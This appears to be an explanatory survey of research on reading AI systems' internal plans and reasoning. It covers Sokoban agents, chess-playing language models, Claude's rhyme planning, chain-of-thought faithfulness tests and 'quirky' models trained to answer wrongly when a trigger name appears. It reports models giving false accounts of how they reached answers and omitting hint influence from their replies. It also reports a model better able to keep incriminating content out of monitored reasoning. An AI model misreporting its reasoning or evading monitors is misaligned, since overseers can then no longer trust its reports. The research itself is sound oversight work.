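Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so a single bad push, such as one into a corner, can make a level unsolvable. Researchers know more about how networks choose a route in this game than about how Leela chooses a move. They have found where the network stores the route and traced much of the procedure that builds it.

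Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the design of these networks in *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019). They built in no planning algorithm and trained the networks with ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that it earns more reward. In the versions that later researchers analyzed, the agent earns ten points for finishing a level and one for each box it puts on a target, and loses a small amount for every step.

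The network has three layers, and each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times, and each run is called a tick. The numbers carry over from tick to tick and from move to move, whereas Leela starts afresh in every position. The plan can therefore change several times before a box moves.

### Reading a route off the board

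In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if it ever does. The correct answers come from the agent's later moves, not from human opinion. The simplest probe uses only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for the square. It has 160 parameters, so it has little capacity to work out a route by itself. When its predictions are drawn on the board as arrows, they usually form chains from boxes to targets.

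The agent never pushes a box off most squares, so a probe could look accurate by always answering "never". Bush and colleagues therefore report a score called F1,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the probe's "up" answers that are right and R is the share of true "up" squares that it finds. In the middle layer P is 0.905 and R is 0.920, which gives an F1 of 0.913, and the other three directions score about the same. A probe that reads the raw board instead scores only about 0.4, even when it can also see the eight surrounding squares.

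Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested a similar probe on harder levels, leaving out the first five steps of each. The probe had an F1 of 0.864 and predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

The plan is more like a map than a list of moves, because it can show several routes at once without showing which the agent will follow first. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict the agent's action a given number of steps ahead, from one to ten, and these did only somewhat better than probes that read the raw board. It is therefore easier for a reporter to predict where a box will go than when.

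### Writing in a different route

To find out whether the agent uses the map, Bush and colleagues changed it. Adding a probe's weights for "up" to a square's activations makes the network represent "up" there more strongly:

new activations = old activations + weights for "up".

Researchers built 200 levels in which one box could take a short or a long route to its target. The agent normally chose the short one. They edited the agent's internal state to represent "never push a box here" along the short route, and to represent the first push of the long route on the box's own square. The agent then solved the level by the long route in 56%, 73% or 81% of cases, depending on which layer they edited. Edits using random weights of similar size worked in at most 32% of cases. Similar edits to the agent's own walking path worked in 90% to 99%.

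In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues' edits changed a box's direction as intended only 49% of the time on standard hard levels. The edits tended to fail when the requested push would have trapped the box. The success rate rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked. Once they stopped editing, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed that instead.

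### How a route grows and disappears

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that the plan can be read without a probe. Each of the network's three layers holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. A channel is one of those numbers taken across all the squares, so the network has 96 channels. Of these, 59 are path channels, which hold parts of routes. For example, a high value in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box right from that square. When the researchers erased what the path channels carried over from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

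A route starts as a few active squares beside a box and a few beside a target. Small grids of weights, which the paper calls plan extension kernels, then extend the activity one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. The kernels that continue in a straight line are stronger than those that turn, so a route tends to turn only when it can't go straight.

Walls and targets add negative values, which stop the route from growing through them. The same kernels can also carry a negative value back along a route that hits a problem, erasing its last few squares. If two routes leave a square in different directions, the channels for those directions suppress each other until only the stronger is left. When the researchers removed the weights behind this competition in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

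Channels for pushes more than about ten steps away do not take part in the competition, so the network can plan to push one box rightward through a square and, much later, another box downward through the same square.

### A level with a dead end

Taufeeque and colleagues follow one revision in detail on a 20-by-20 level, much larger than the boards used in training. The plan starts as two pieces, one growing from the box and the other growing back from the target. The piece growing from the target reaches a junction, D1, where it can continue upwards, so that the box would arrive from above, or turn left, so that the box would arrive from the left.

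The straight-line kernels are stronger, so the route continues upwards. It meets a wall at D2, turns, and by step 5 has hit another wall at D3. A negative value forms at D3 and spreads back towards D2, which weakens the upward route at D1. The route to the left can then grow and eventually joins the piece that started at the box.

To check this account, Taufeeque and colleagues forced the values around D3 to be positive. The network no longer backed out of the dead end, and its plan ran through the wall. They repeated the test on cases from 512 levels in which part of a route suddenly lost more than half its strength next to a negative square. Making that square positive prevented the loss in 85% of cases for the long-term channels but only 49% for the short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative values in short-term channels, such as competition between directions.

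| Moment | What the plan contains | Honest answer to "Where will this box go?" |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Two pieces that do not meet | Along its first few squares, with no complete route yet |
| Step 5 | A route up from D1 that ends at a wall | The current route enters D1 from above, but it is blocked |
| After the revision | One route from box to target | Into D1 from the left, then on to the target |

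Before the route reaches the wall at D3, the answer "it will enter D1 from above" is false but honest, because the network contains no better answer yet. Its honesty is harder to judge once the negative value has formed at D3 but has not yet affected D1, because one part of the network's memory now registers the obstacle while another still holds the route. A reporter that reads only D1 will miss the obstacle, so it has to read the whole route to answer honestly.

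### Answers that depend on how long the agent thinks

The question "where will this box go?" can be about the agent's current plan or about what will actually happen. Bush and colleagues built levels in which the two answers differ. A box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. If the agent pushes the near box onto the near target, it shuts itself out of the corridor and can't finish.

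In the examples with a corridor 14 squares long, the agent plans at the third tick to make this push. Left alone, it carries out the plan and fails. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the plan extended backward from the far end of the corridor to the entrance, the first push changed, and the agent solved the level.

The activations at the third tick are the same in both runs, so the forecast "onto the near target" is correct in only one of them. A reporter can't determine how long the experimenters will make the agent wait. It can give the current plan and, by comparing one tick with the next, add that the plan is still growing. Longer corridors take more time. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent didn't have to wait when the corridor was two squares long, but it needed two extra steps for ten squares and three for fourteen.

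Bush and colleagues could sometimes make this waiting unnecessary by editing the plan directly. The agent solved none of another 200 corridor levels unaided, but it solved some when they edited the network's representation of the corridor's entrance to indicate that the agent would step there. This edit worked very well in the second layer, while writing in a new push for the box did no better there than random edits. In the third layer, editing the box's push worked much better than editing the agent's step. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between plans in or just after the second layer. In these edited runs, a reporter would be right about where the agent will go, but wrong if it explained that the plan had grown back from the end of the corridor.

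Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that six extra steps raised the agent's success rate on standard levels by 4.7%. In the levels that the agent solved only with this extra time, it had pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have the time.

The agent also gains time to plan by walking in circles, although every step reduces its reward. On hard levels, the plan's F1 was 51% at the start of a circle, versus 68% at similar moments elsewhere, and it then improved faster than usual. Forcing the agent to wait six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. A reporter with access to the plan could explain that the plan is unfinished, whereas someone watching the agent might conclude that it is lost.

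### Whether to mention the abandoned plan

A complete answer has to include the dead end at D3 if the person asking might act on it, for example by removing the wall, but can leave it out if they only want to know where the box will end up. The agent itself can't be relied on to notice that a wall has been removed. When Bush and colleagues removed a wall partway through five levels to open a shorter route, the plan switched to the new route in three levels and didn't change in the other two.

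The network erases an abandoned route by lowering the same values that stored it, so the plan may no longer show that route when someone asks about it. A reporter that reads only the final tick could then report which way the box will go but not the abandoned route. Saving the earlier ticks solves this and takes little memory, since one copy of the activations that the probes read is 3 × 32 × 64 = 6,144 numbers on an 8-by-8 board.

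The reporter doesn't need to list every square that was ever active, but it should mention an abandoned route if it reached a definite obstacle that the listener might misjudge or be able to change.

### Checking the reasons as well as the route

Researchers know enough about the agent's procedure to check a reporter's explanations of it. For example, the agent takes the shorter of two routes on most levels, but Taufeeque and colleagues showed in 2025 that it doesn't choose a route because it is shorter. A human simulator, asked why the agent chose that route, would wrongly give its length as the reason.

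In one experiment, the network started with two partly built routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to complete. The network chose the longer route, which arrived with stronger activity because its last stretch suited the straight-line kernels. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one still had two, the network chose the shorter route. It favours whichever route connects first, which is normally the shorter one because routes grow about one square at a time.

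When two routes are equally good, the agent's choice can depend on a slight bias in the weights, which in one example favoured down over right. The honest explanation is then that nothing about the level decided the choice. A person labelling the agent's moves would probably find a reason anyway, and a reporter trained on such labels would learn to do the same.

The known procedure also explains some failures. The 2024 agent solved zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 but no larger ones, however long it waited. The later work found that activity fades as a route gets longer. Multiplying the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2 let the network solve these levels up to 25 by 25. So if someone asks about a large board, an honest report may have to say that the agent found no route rather than that none exists.

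Four more networks of the same design, trained separately, developed similar channels and kernels. But the networks are all small, at about 1.3 million parameters, and the detailed account covers one design playing one game. Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the 96 channels. They also can't explain how the agent decides to switch from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes the plan.

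The questions are also unusually easy. The network uses a concept that people also have, pushing a box to the right, and anyone can check the answer by watching the box. A reporter that fails here is unlikely to do well on the vault, but success would be only weak evidence that it can report facts that people can't observe or have no concepts for.

### Whether this is search

Bush and colleagues liken the procedure to a search that runs from both ends and extends several routes in parallel. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and acts on the result. Their evidence for evaluation comes from hand-built levels. In some, the agent first plans to send two boxes to the same target, then changes its plan for one of them.

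Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that the agent does not search. They defined search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and picking the one with the highest value. They found no stored value for each plan. The waiting time that helped on a level also did not correlate with the number of positions examined by A*, a standard search algorithm. They said the agent might still be searching with a different heuristic.

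The 2025 work, which shares several researchers with the 2024 paper, is closer to the view of Bush and colleagues. Taufeeque and colleagues now argue that a route's activity works somewhat like a value, since targets add to it, obstacles subtract from it and the network selects the stronger route. They call the network a mesa-optimizer, the term that *Risks from Learned Optimization* uses for a trained system that itself optimises for a goal. They add that this goal differs slightly from the reward, because the reward penalises every step but the activity does not measure a route's length.

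The mechanism fits the 2024 definition if the strength of a route at one square counts as the value of a partial plan. That reading is reasonable, but the mesa-optimizer claim depends on it, and the paper lists several ways in which the activity differs from an ordinary value function. No one has found a number here that rates a whole route. A chess program searching a game tree can often give a score or a bound for a line it rejected, but the Sokoban reporter can say only that the route hit a wall or lost to a stronger one.

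## Language models that search in writing or plan unseen

Researchers had to work out what the Sokoban agent's activations mean before they could read its plan. A language model can write out its search step by step before it answers, in text called a chain of thought. If that text accurately recorded how the model reached its answer, people could read it and would not need to train a reporter. Chess is a good place to test this, because researchers can check every line the model writes against the rules and a strong engine.

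### A search tree in one reply

Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, began with a transformer of 2.7 billion parameters that they trained only on text about board games. Given a chess position, it can list the legal moves, each with a token for its chance of winning, and then name the best one. The training scores came from Stockfish, which measures an advantage in hundredths of a pawn. The researchers converted each score s into a percentage,

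win % = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × s)) − 1),

so a lead of one pawn (s = 100) corresponds to about 59%. They divided the percentages into 64 intervals and gave each interval its own token. Without writing any search, this model had an estimated rating of 2,923, which is grandmaster level.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model to write out a search tree. The prompt sets how many moves to try in each position (the breadth) and how many turns to look beyond the first list of moves (the depth). The model lists the moves in the current position, writes out the position that follows one of the best, lists the replies there, and finishes that branch before starting the next. It then uses minimax to carry the scores back to the starting position and names a move. It does all of this in one reply, without help from a chess program.

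To make the training trees, the researchers scored positions with Stockfish and expanded the top five moves to a depth of three. They pruned the trees to various sizes, leaving out the largest size because it did not fit in the model's context. Trees made up about four million of the ten million fine-tuning examples.

In one example, with a breadth of 3 and a depth of 1, the model's first list scores a move to d6 highest. The model then writes out the positions after its three top-scoring moves, lists the replies, and switches to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

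The model's rating rose with the size of the written tree, up to a breadth of 4 and a depth of 2 (1 + 4 + 16 = 21 positions in a full tree). Schultz and colleagues emphasise a larger gain of about 300 rating points, but it comes from a different method, in which an ordinary program runs a Monte Carlo tree search and calls the model up to 2,000 times per move. They stopped the written-search games once either side was 12 pawns ahead. The training trees did not show the quickest way to win, and the model sometimes moved its pieces aimlessly in won positions.

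### What the tree leaves out

Almost all the positions in the tree are probably correct. Before fine-tuning, the model wrote the position after a move correctly in practically every Lichess puzzle the researchers tried, and in 99.6% of randomly generated positions that would never arise in normal play. Still, if a tree had 20 new positions, each with an independent 0.4% chance of being wrong, it would have about an 8% chance (1 − 0.996²⁰) of containing a mistake. That chance should be much lower for ordinary positions. The fine-tuned model also produced a tree of the requested shape 99.6% of the time, but a correctly shaped tree can still contain bad scores.

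The scores are harder to explain. For each one, the model predicts the score Stockfish would give after searching for a second or more, but it writes out none of that search. The model may do some look-ahead inside its layers, as Leela does, or it may recognise a pattern. The text therefore doesn't show why a position at the edge of the tree scores 70%.

The written scores also leave out the model's uncertainty, because the model assigns a probability to each of the 64 tokens but writes only one. In one position, it put most of the probability for a safe rook move on a 40% to 45% chance of winning. For a bishop sacrifice, which Stockfish ranks best, it spread the probability over low, even and high chances. When the researchers picked moves by the average over all the tokens instead of the most likely token, the model's rating rose from 2,875 to 2,923. Those 48 points are a rough measure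 of how much useful information the written scores omit. This latent knowledge is easy to elicit, since anyone who runs the model can read the probabilities. A complete answer about the sacrifice would include the spread, because a player who only needs a draw might avoid the risk.

### Whether the move depends on the tree

A model could learn to imitate the training trees in two ways. It could carry the scores back through the tree and choose the move with the best result, or it could judge the best move from the board alone and write a tree first only because the format requires one. Where both methods give the same move, the training data cannot show which one the model learned, just as they could not separate a direct translator from a human simulator.

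The switch to the capture on g6 and the gain from larger trees suggest that the model uses what it writes. But as Schultz and colleagues note, language models can improve on some problems because extra tokens allow more computation, even when the tokens are meaningless. A better test would change the scores in a finished tree so that minimax favoured another move, then check which move the model chose. Schultz and colleagues measured playing strength and the shape of the tree instead.

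*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) describes a test of this kind for models that play four-in-a-row on a board of four rows and nine columns. A language model labels each paragraph of the player's reasoning with the first move it concerns. The researchers then delete the paragraphs that analyse a particular move, let the player continue from the edited text, and see whether it chooses differently. A different choice is evidence that the deleted branch mattered, but the same choice is harder to interpret because the player may have ignored the branch the first time or repeated the analysis without writing it down.

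Experiments with mazes show that a model can write out an invalid search and still give the correct answer. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) trained transformers on mazes solved by A*, which keeps one list of squares to explore and another of squares it has finished with. Each training example contained a trace of every change to these lists, followed by the path. Because the rules of A* are exact, a program can check whether a trace follows them. Even models trained only on correct traces sometimes wrote a correct path after an invalid trace, and the link between a valid trace and a correct path weakened as the mazes got harder.

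*Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which researchers trained models on mazes paired with traces from other mazes. Further training that rewarded correct answers made these models more accurate, but their traces remained almost entirely invalid. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that the model reached it through the search it wrote out first. These models solve only one kind of puzzle, so the result doesn't show that traces in general are meaningless.

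Developers sometimes train models on text that misdescribes how its writer found the answer. The method in *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026) gives a teacher model the solution to a chess puzzle and has it write four to ten sentences as if it were discovering the solution. The aim is to teach a student model to find solutions rather than justify them. The chess may be entirely correct, but the account of the discovery is invented, and the student may learn to write similar accounts regardless of how it finds its own moves.

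The judge in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) is instructed to act as a grandmaster and rate an analysis by how badly its mistakes and illegal moves affect it. A good grade is evidence that the analysis is right about the position, but not that the model chose the move for the reasons given.

### A rhyme chosen a line ahead

Language models also plan without writing anything down. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, writes rhyming couplets. They built a substitute for parts of the network out of 30 million features, which are units that often correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or a particular rhyme. They traced which features led to a given word, then tested the result by changing those features in the original model.

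In one couplet, the first line ends with "grab it" and the model continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model looked for a rhyme before writing the second line, rather than after writing most of it. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. The sound of "it" had activated features for the rhyme, and these had activated features for the two candidate words.

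The researchers then suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. This edit changed the last word of the line when they made it at the line break, but had no effect at any other token. In a random sample of 25 poems, they added "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time.

The planned word also shapes the words before it. When the researchers added "green" after a first line about moonlight, the model produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which departs from the original line at the first word. In the rabbit couplet, the "rabbit" features help produce "like", which sets up the comparison. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model used a transition that suited "habit" instead.

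Like the evidence for Leela's future moves, this meets both parts of ARC's test. A reporter reading the line break could say that the line will probably end with "rabbit" and that "habit" is also a candidate. It should not say that the model composed both lines and compared them, because the experiments show two candidate words, not complete lines.

Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Claude 3.5 Haiku may not always plan, or their features may miss some of its plans. Their method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successful ones. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes planning circuits in other language models that resemble the one Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for rhymes.

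### An addition explained by the school method

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. They traced the answer to two calculations that run in parallel. One estimates the sum, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activating a feature for a sum near 92. The other finds the last digit, using features that act like an entry in a memorised table: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. The model combines the two results, and 95 is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

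They then asked the model how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. But when they traced how the model produced 95 in this conversation, they found the same features as before, which do not carry the 1.

The answer, 95, is correct, and the school method is a valid way to get it, so a teacher checking the explanation would find no mistake. Only the claim that the model used this method is false.

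Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning the two skills separately. It learned to do arithmetic because training rewarded correct results, but it learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text. When asked about its method, the model therefore acts as a human simulator, even though nobody trained it as a reporter on this question.

The false explanation may still be honest in the sense used here, because the model may have no better one. Its activations represent "near 92" and "ends in 5", but the experiment doesn't show that they represent its method of adding by these two routes. A system can carry out a procedure without keeping a description of it. If the model had learned that its accounts of its own methods are unreliable, it could give a better answer by saying that it does not know how it got 95 and offering the school method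 as a way to check the result.

Questions about process therefore differ from questions about facts. In the vault example, a direct translator can translate the predictor's representation of the theft, but a language model may have no representation of how it added two numbers. In that case, someone has to trace the computation from outside, as the researchers did. A chess program that saves its search is easier to question because the saved record describes the process.

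The false explanation doesn't matter to someone who only needs the sum, but it can mislead someone deciding whether to trust the model with longer numbers. The school method works for numbers of any length, whereas combining an estimate with a memorised last digit might not. A complete answer for that person has to include both routes the model used.

Models sometimes settle on the answer to a problem before they write the steps. In another maths example in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's post about this research, the model chooses the number its calculation should reach and then finds steps that lead to it. A reader commenting on the Alignment Forum version compared this to the couplet, where the model chooses "rabbit" and then finds a line that ends with it.

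### How often the reasoning mentions a hint

Researchers can test some claims about how a model reached its answer without tracing the network's computation, by supplying one of the causes of the answer themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and its written reasoning ought to include that influence.

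Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of such a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model not trained to reason. Chen and colleagues (2025) reported lower rates for reasoning models, 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

A newer and larger test comes from Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, who gave 498 questions to 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. Written hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. A judge model found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 69.7% of these, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models were not clearly better. The kind of hint mattered a lot:

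| What the hint told the model | Reasoning acknowledged its influence |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| A tag in the question marks this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this answer | 79.4% |

The rates depend heavily on the wording of the hints and on what counts as an acknowledgement. DeepSeek-R1's rate in this test was 74.8%, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that his more explicit hints, a more lenient judge and possible updates to the model explain the difference. His second method accepted any reasoning that contained certain key phrases and sent the rest to a panel of judge models. For the professor hint, this method gave a rate of 97.3% instead of 53.9%. A model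 that writes that a professor favours C, then gives unrelated reasons for choosing C, has mentioned the hint without reporting that the hint changed its answer.

Users may see only the final reply, which usually contains much less than the reasoning. By a rough keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final replies. GPT-OSS-120B did so in 93% of its reasoning and in none of its replies. Young thinks this suggests that models systematically suppress what they have recognised. A simpler explanation may account for at least some of the gap, since the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer and a short reply leaves out most of the reasoning. Either way, the reply is incomplete, because a person who knew that the answer came from a tag in the question would trust it less.

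Models also give unfaithful reasons when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) compares a model's answers to contradictory questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether B is longer than A. A model that answers "yes" to both, with a different argument each time, probably did not get both answers from its arguments. Reasoning models did better on such tests but were still not entirely faithful.

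### Whether the stated reason predicts the answer

Researchers can also test a model's stated reasons by changing whatever it called decisive. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a version in which researchers alter the question based on the reasons the model gave, then check whether its answer changes as those reasons imply. If a model said it rejected a chess move because of a knight check, researchers could remove the knight and see whether the model now accepts the move.

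This test would catch many invented reasons, but not the one about carrying the 1. That explanation implies that the model will answer 94 if someone changes 59 to 58. The two parallel routes should also lead to 94, so the model would pass the test with a false account of its method. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites Parcalabescu and Frank's more general objection that existing faithfulness tests can be seen as measuring whether outputs are consistent rather than how the model works inside.

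Researchers can also interfere with the reasoning text. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* reviews earlier experiments in which models could still reach the right answer after researchers cut their reasoning short or inserted errors into it. In those cases, the answer did not depend on every written step. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites newer work on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on its answer. It also cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task.

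One reason to trust the written chess tree more than the explanation of the addition is that the model found the capture on g6 only after writing out further positions. The model gave the sum before anyone asked for its method, so the explanation could not have helped it find the sum. The model may have needed the tree to find the right chess move, but the tree may still not be a full account of how it chose that move.

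### Written reasoning in late 2026

The usefulness of written reasoning also depends on how a model is built and trained. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI found Astra better aligned overall than Sol. The company still concludes that developers need ways to audit a model besides reading its chain of thought.

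In the same month, Fortune (2026) reported that several AI safety experts were alarmed by OpenAI's use of looped transformers in Astra. A looped transformer passes its activations through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation before it writes a word. The experts feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read the steps of a model's reasoning. They did not necessarily think that it made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

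The Sokoban agent also repeats its layers before each move, and researchers can still read its plan, but its network is tiny and plays a single game.

### Words that a model is ready to say

Activations may reveal some reasoning that a model doesn't write. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a way to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in the activations would affect the network's final activations at the current token or a later one, and average the result:

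J = average of ∂(final activations, now or later) / ∂(activations at this layer now).

The new method, the Jacobian lens, multiplies a layer's activations by J, an average Jacobian taken over many positions in a thousand texts. Passing the result to the output stage gives a ranked list of words. The logit lens, which researchers used on Leela, assumes that every layer stores information in the same format as the final layer, whereas the Jacobian lens corrects for changes in format between layers. Averaging over many texts also helps to separate concepts that the model can generally talk about from those that happen to lead to a particular word in one text.

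When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the count progressed, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the reply. In other cases it showed that the model had noticed a bug in code or had recognised that search results contained planted instructions. A reporter could use such words to tell a person what the model had noticed but not mentioned.

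The model also uses these representations. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, once the representation of "France" is active, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers suppressed the representations, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but it struggled with more complex reasoning.

Most of the network's features lie outside this set, so a model can probably put only a small part of its processing into words. The two routes for adding 36 and 59 may be in the part it cannot report. That would explain why the model described the school method instead, but nobody has shown it, since the addition experiment used a different model and method.

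Gurnee and colleagues call the lens approximate and incomplete. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it would miss an unnamed chess pattern like those the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero. It also selects concepts by whether the model is ready to output them, so they may not be true. If the model were about to explain how it added two numbers, the lens might show "carry" even if the model had not carried anything. To check, researchers would have to suppress the representation of "carry" and see whether the sum changed.

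Training a model to give better reports could also change the process it reports on. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even when nobody interrupted, and most of the improvement disappeared when they removed the new representations from its activations. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* suggests training models so that their behaviour matches their stated reasons. Such training could make an explanation true by leading the model to reason as it describes. It could also teach the model to choose explanations that merely pass a consistency test. Developers would have to trace the computation again to find out which had happened.

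## Language models trained to give wrong answers

The experiments with hints show that a model's written reasoning can omit a cause of its answer, but they don't test whether researchers can find the truth in the model's activations. That test requires a model that gives a wrong answer although it can work out the right one. Researchers can train a model to answer wrongly when the prompt contains a particular name, and correctly otherwise. Its correct answers without the name are evidence that it can do the task. Because the researchers know the right answer to every question, they can check whether a method recovers it from the activations.

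### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, assembled twelve sets of questions with two possible answers each. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when "Alice" appears in the prompt and to follow a mistaken rule when "Bob" appears. Some of Bob's rules are:

| Question | What Bob goes by |
|---|---|
| Is this sum right? | Whether it equals the true sum with the first digit raised by one |
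| Is this city in the Northern hemisphere? | Whether its longitude is above zero |
| Did this person write this book? | Whether the first name is right |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Whether the second contains a word such as "not" |

A model should therefore reject 23 + 45 = 78 for Alice and accept it for Bob. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned each of eight base models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, separately on each set, which gave 96 "quirky" models.

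They trained linear probes on activations from Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. On Alice's prompts, the truth and the answer the model is about to give are the same, so a probe could learn to track either. These two possibilities resemble the direct translator and the human simulator, except that the bad reporter here predicts the model's own output instead of a person's belief. On Bob's prompts, the truth and the output differ. Probes in the middle layers mostly still tracked the truth, whereas those in later layers sometimes tracked the output.

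A developer without trustworthy labels for Bob's prompts can't test every layer on those prompts to find the best one. Mallen and colleagues suggest using the earliest layer at which the probe achieves at least 95% of its best improvement over chance, measured on the kind of prompt it was trained on.

An honest answer about 23 + 45 = 78 is that the sum is wrong. A complete answer might add that the model will accept the equation because Bob's name is in the prompt, which would help someone decide whether to trust the model's other answers. A probe can't explain this because it only outputs a score for "true".

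### What the 89% measures

The best probe recovered 89% of a gap, which is different from being right 89% of the time. Mallen and colleagues score probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. They then calculate

share recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor, which averages 0.53, comes from a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers and measures how well those answers happen to track the truth. The ceiling, which averages 0.89, comes from a probe trained on the right answers with Alice's prompts. Recovering 89% of the 0.36 difference therefore means an AUROC of about 0.53 + 0.89 × 0.36 = 0.85.

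In a harder test, the probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This is closer to the vault example, where people can label only the cases they can follow. The best probe recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79.

The results behind these averages vary widely. On the hard test, the best method recovered 92% for the hemisphere questions but only 40% for a set of science questions. For the questions about book authors, the percentage is meaningless because the floor and the ceiling were both about 0.64.

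A probe can also recover a high percentage of what a network has learned when the network barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. One set consists of sums modulo 113 (the remainder after dividing the sum by 113). On its hard questions, the ceiling was only 0.60 and the floor 0.48, so the 73% that the best method recovered corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.57.

The results also depend on how the models learned to be wrong. The main experiments changed the weights only slightly. Full fine-tuning lowered the best method's figure on the hard test from 76% to 69%, averaged over all but the largest model. Mallen and colleagues add that the fine-tuning did not have to compete for space with a lot of other knowledge, so the finding may not extend to every persona a language model can adopt. They also did not test a model that never tracks the truth but gives true answers wherever people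 can check. ARC worries most about this case, in which a probe trained on Alice's prompts would have no truthful computation to find.

The same study tested anomaly detection. A detector learned the usual pattern of probe scores across all layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the scores on a new question departed from that pattern. The best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. The later work on quirky models described above used other detectors and had more mixed results.

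### Looking for truth without labels

Two of the seven probing methods in that comparison can be used without knowing which answers are right. The better known is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Like the method that found AlphaZero's unnamed concepts, CCS uses no human labels.

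CCS takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and runs the model on it twice, once with "Yes" as the answer and once with "No". After removing the average difference between the "Yes" and "No" versions, it trains a probe to give each version a probability of being true. Call these p⁺ and p⁻. For each question, the loss is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term makes the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one, as they should. The second stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for every statement.

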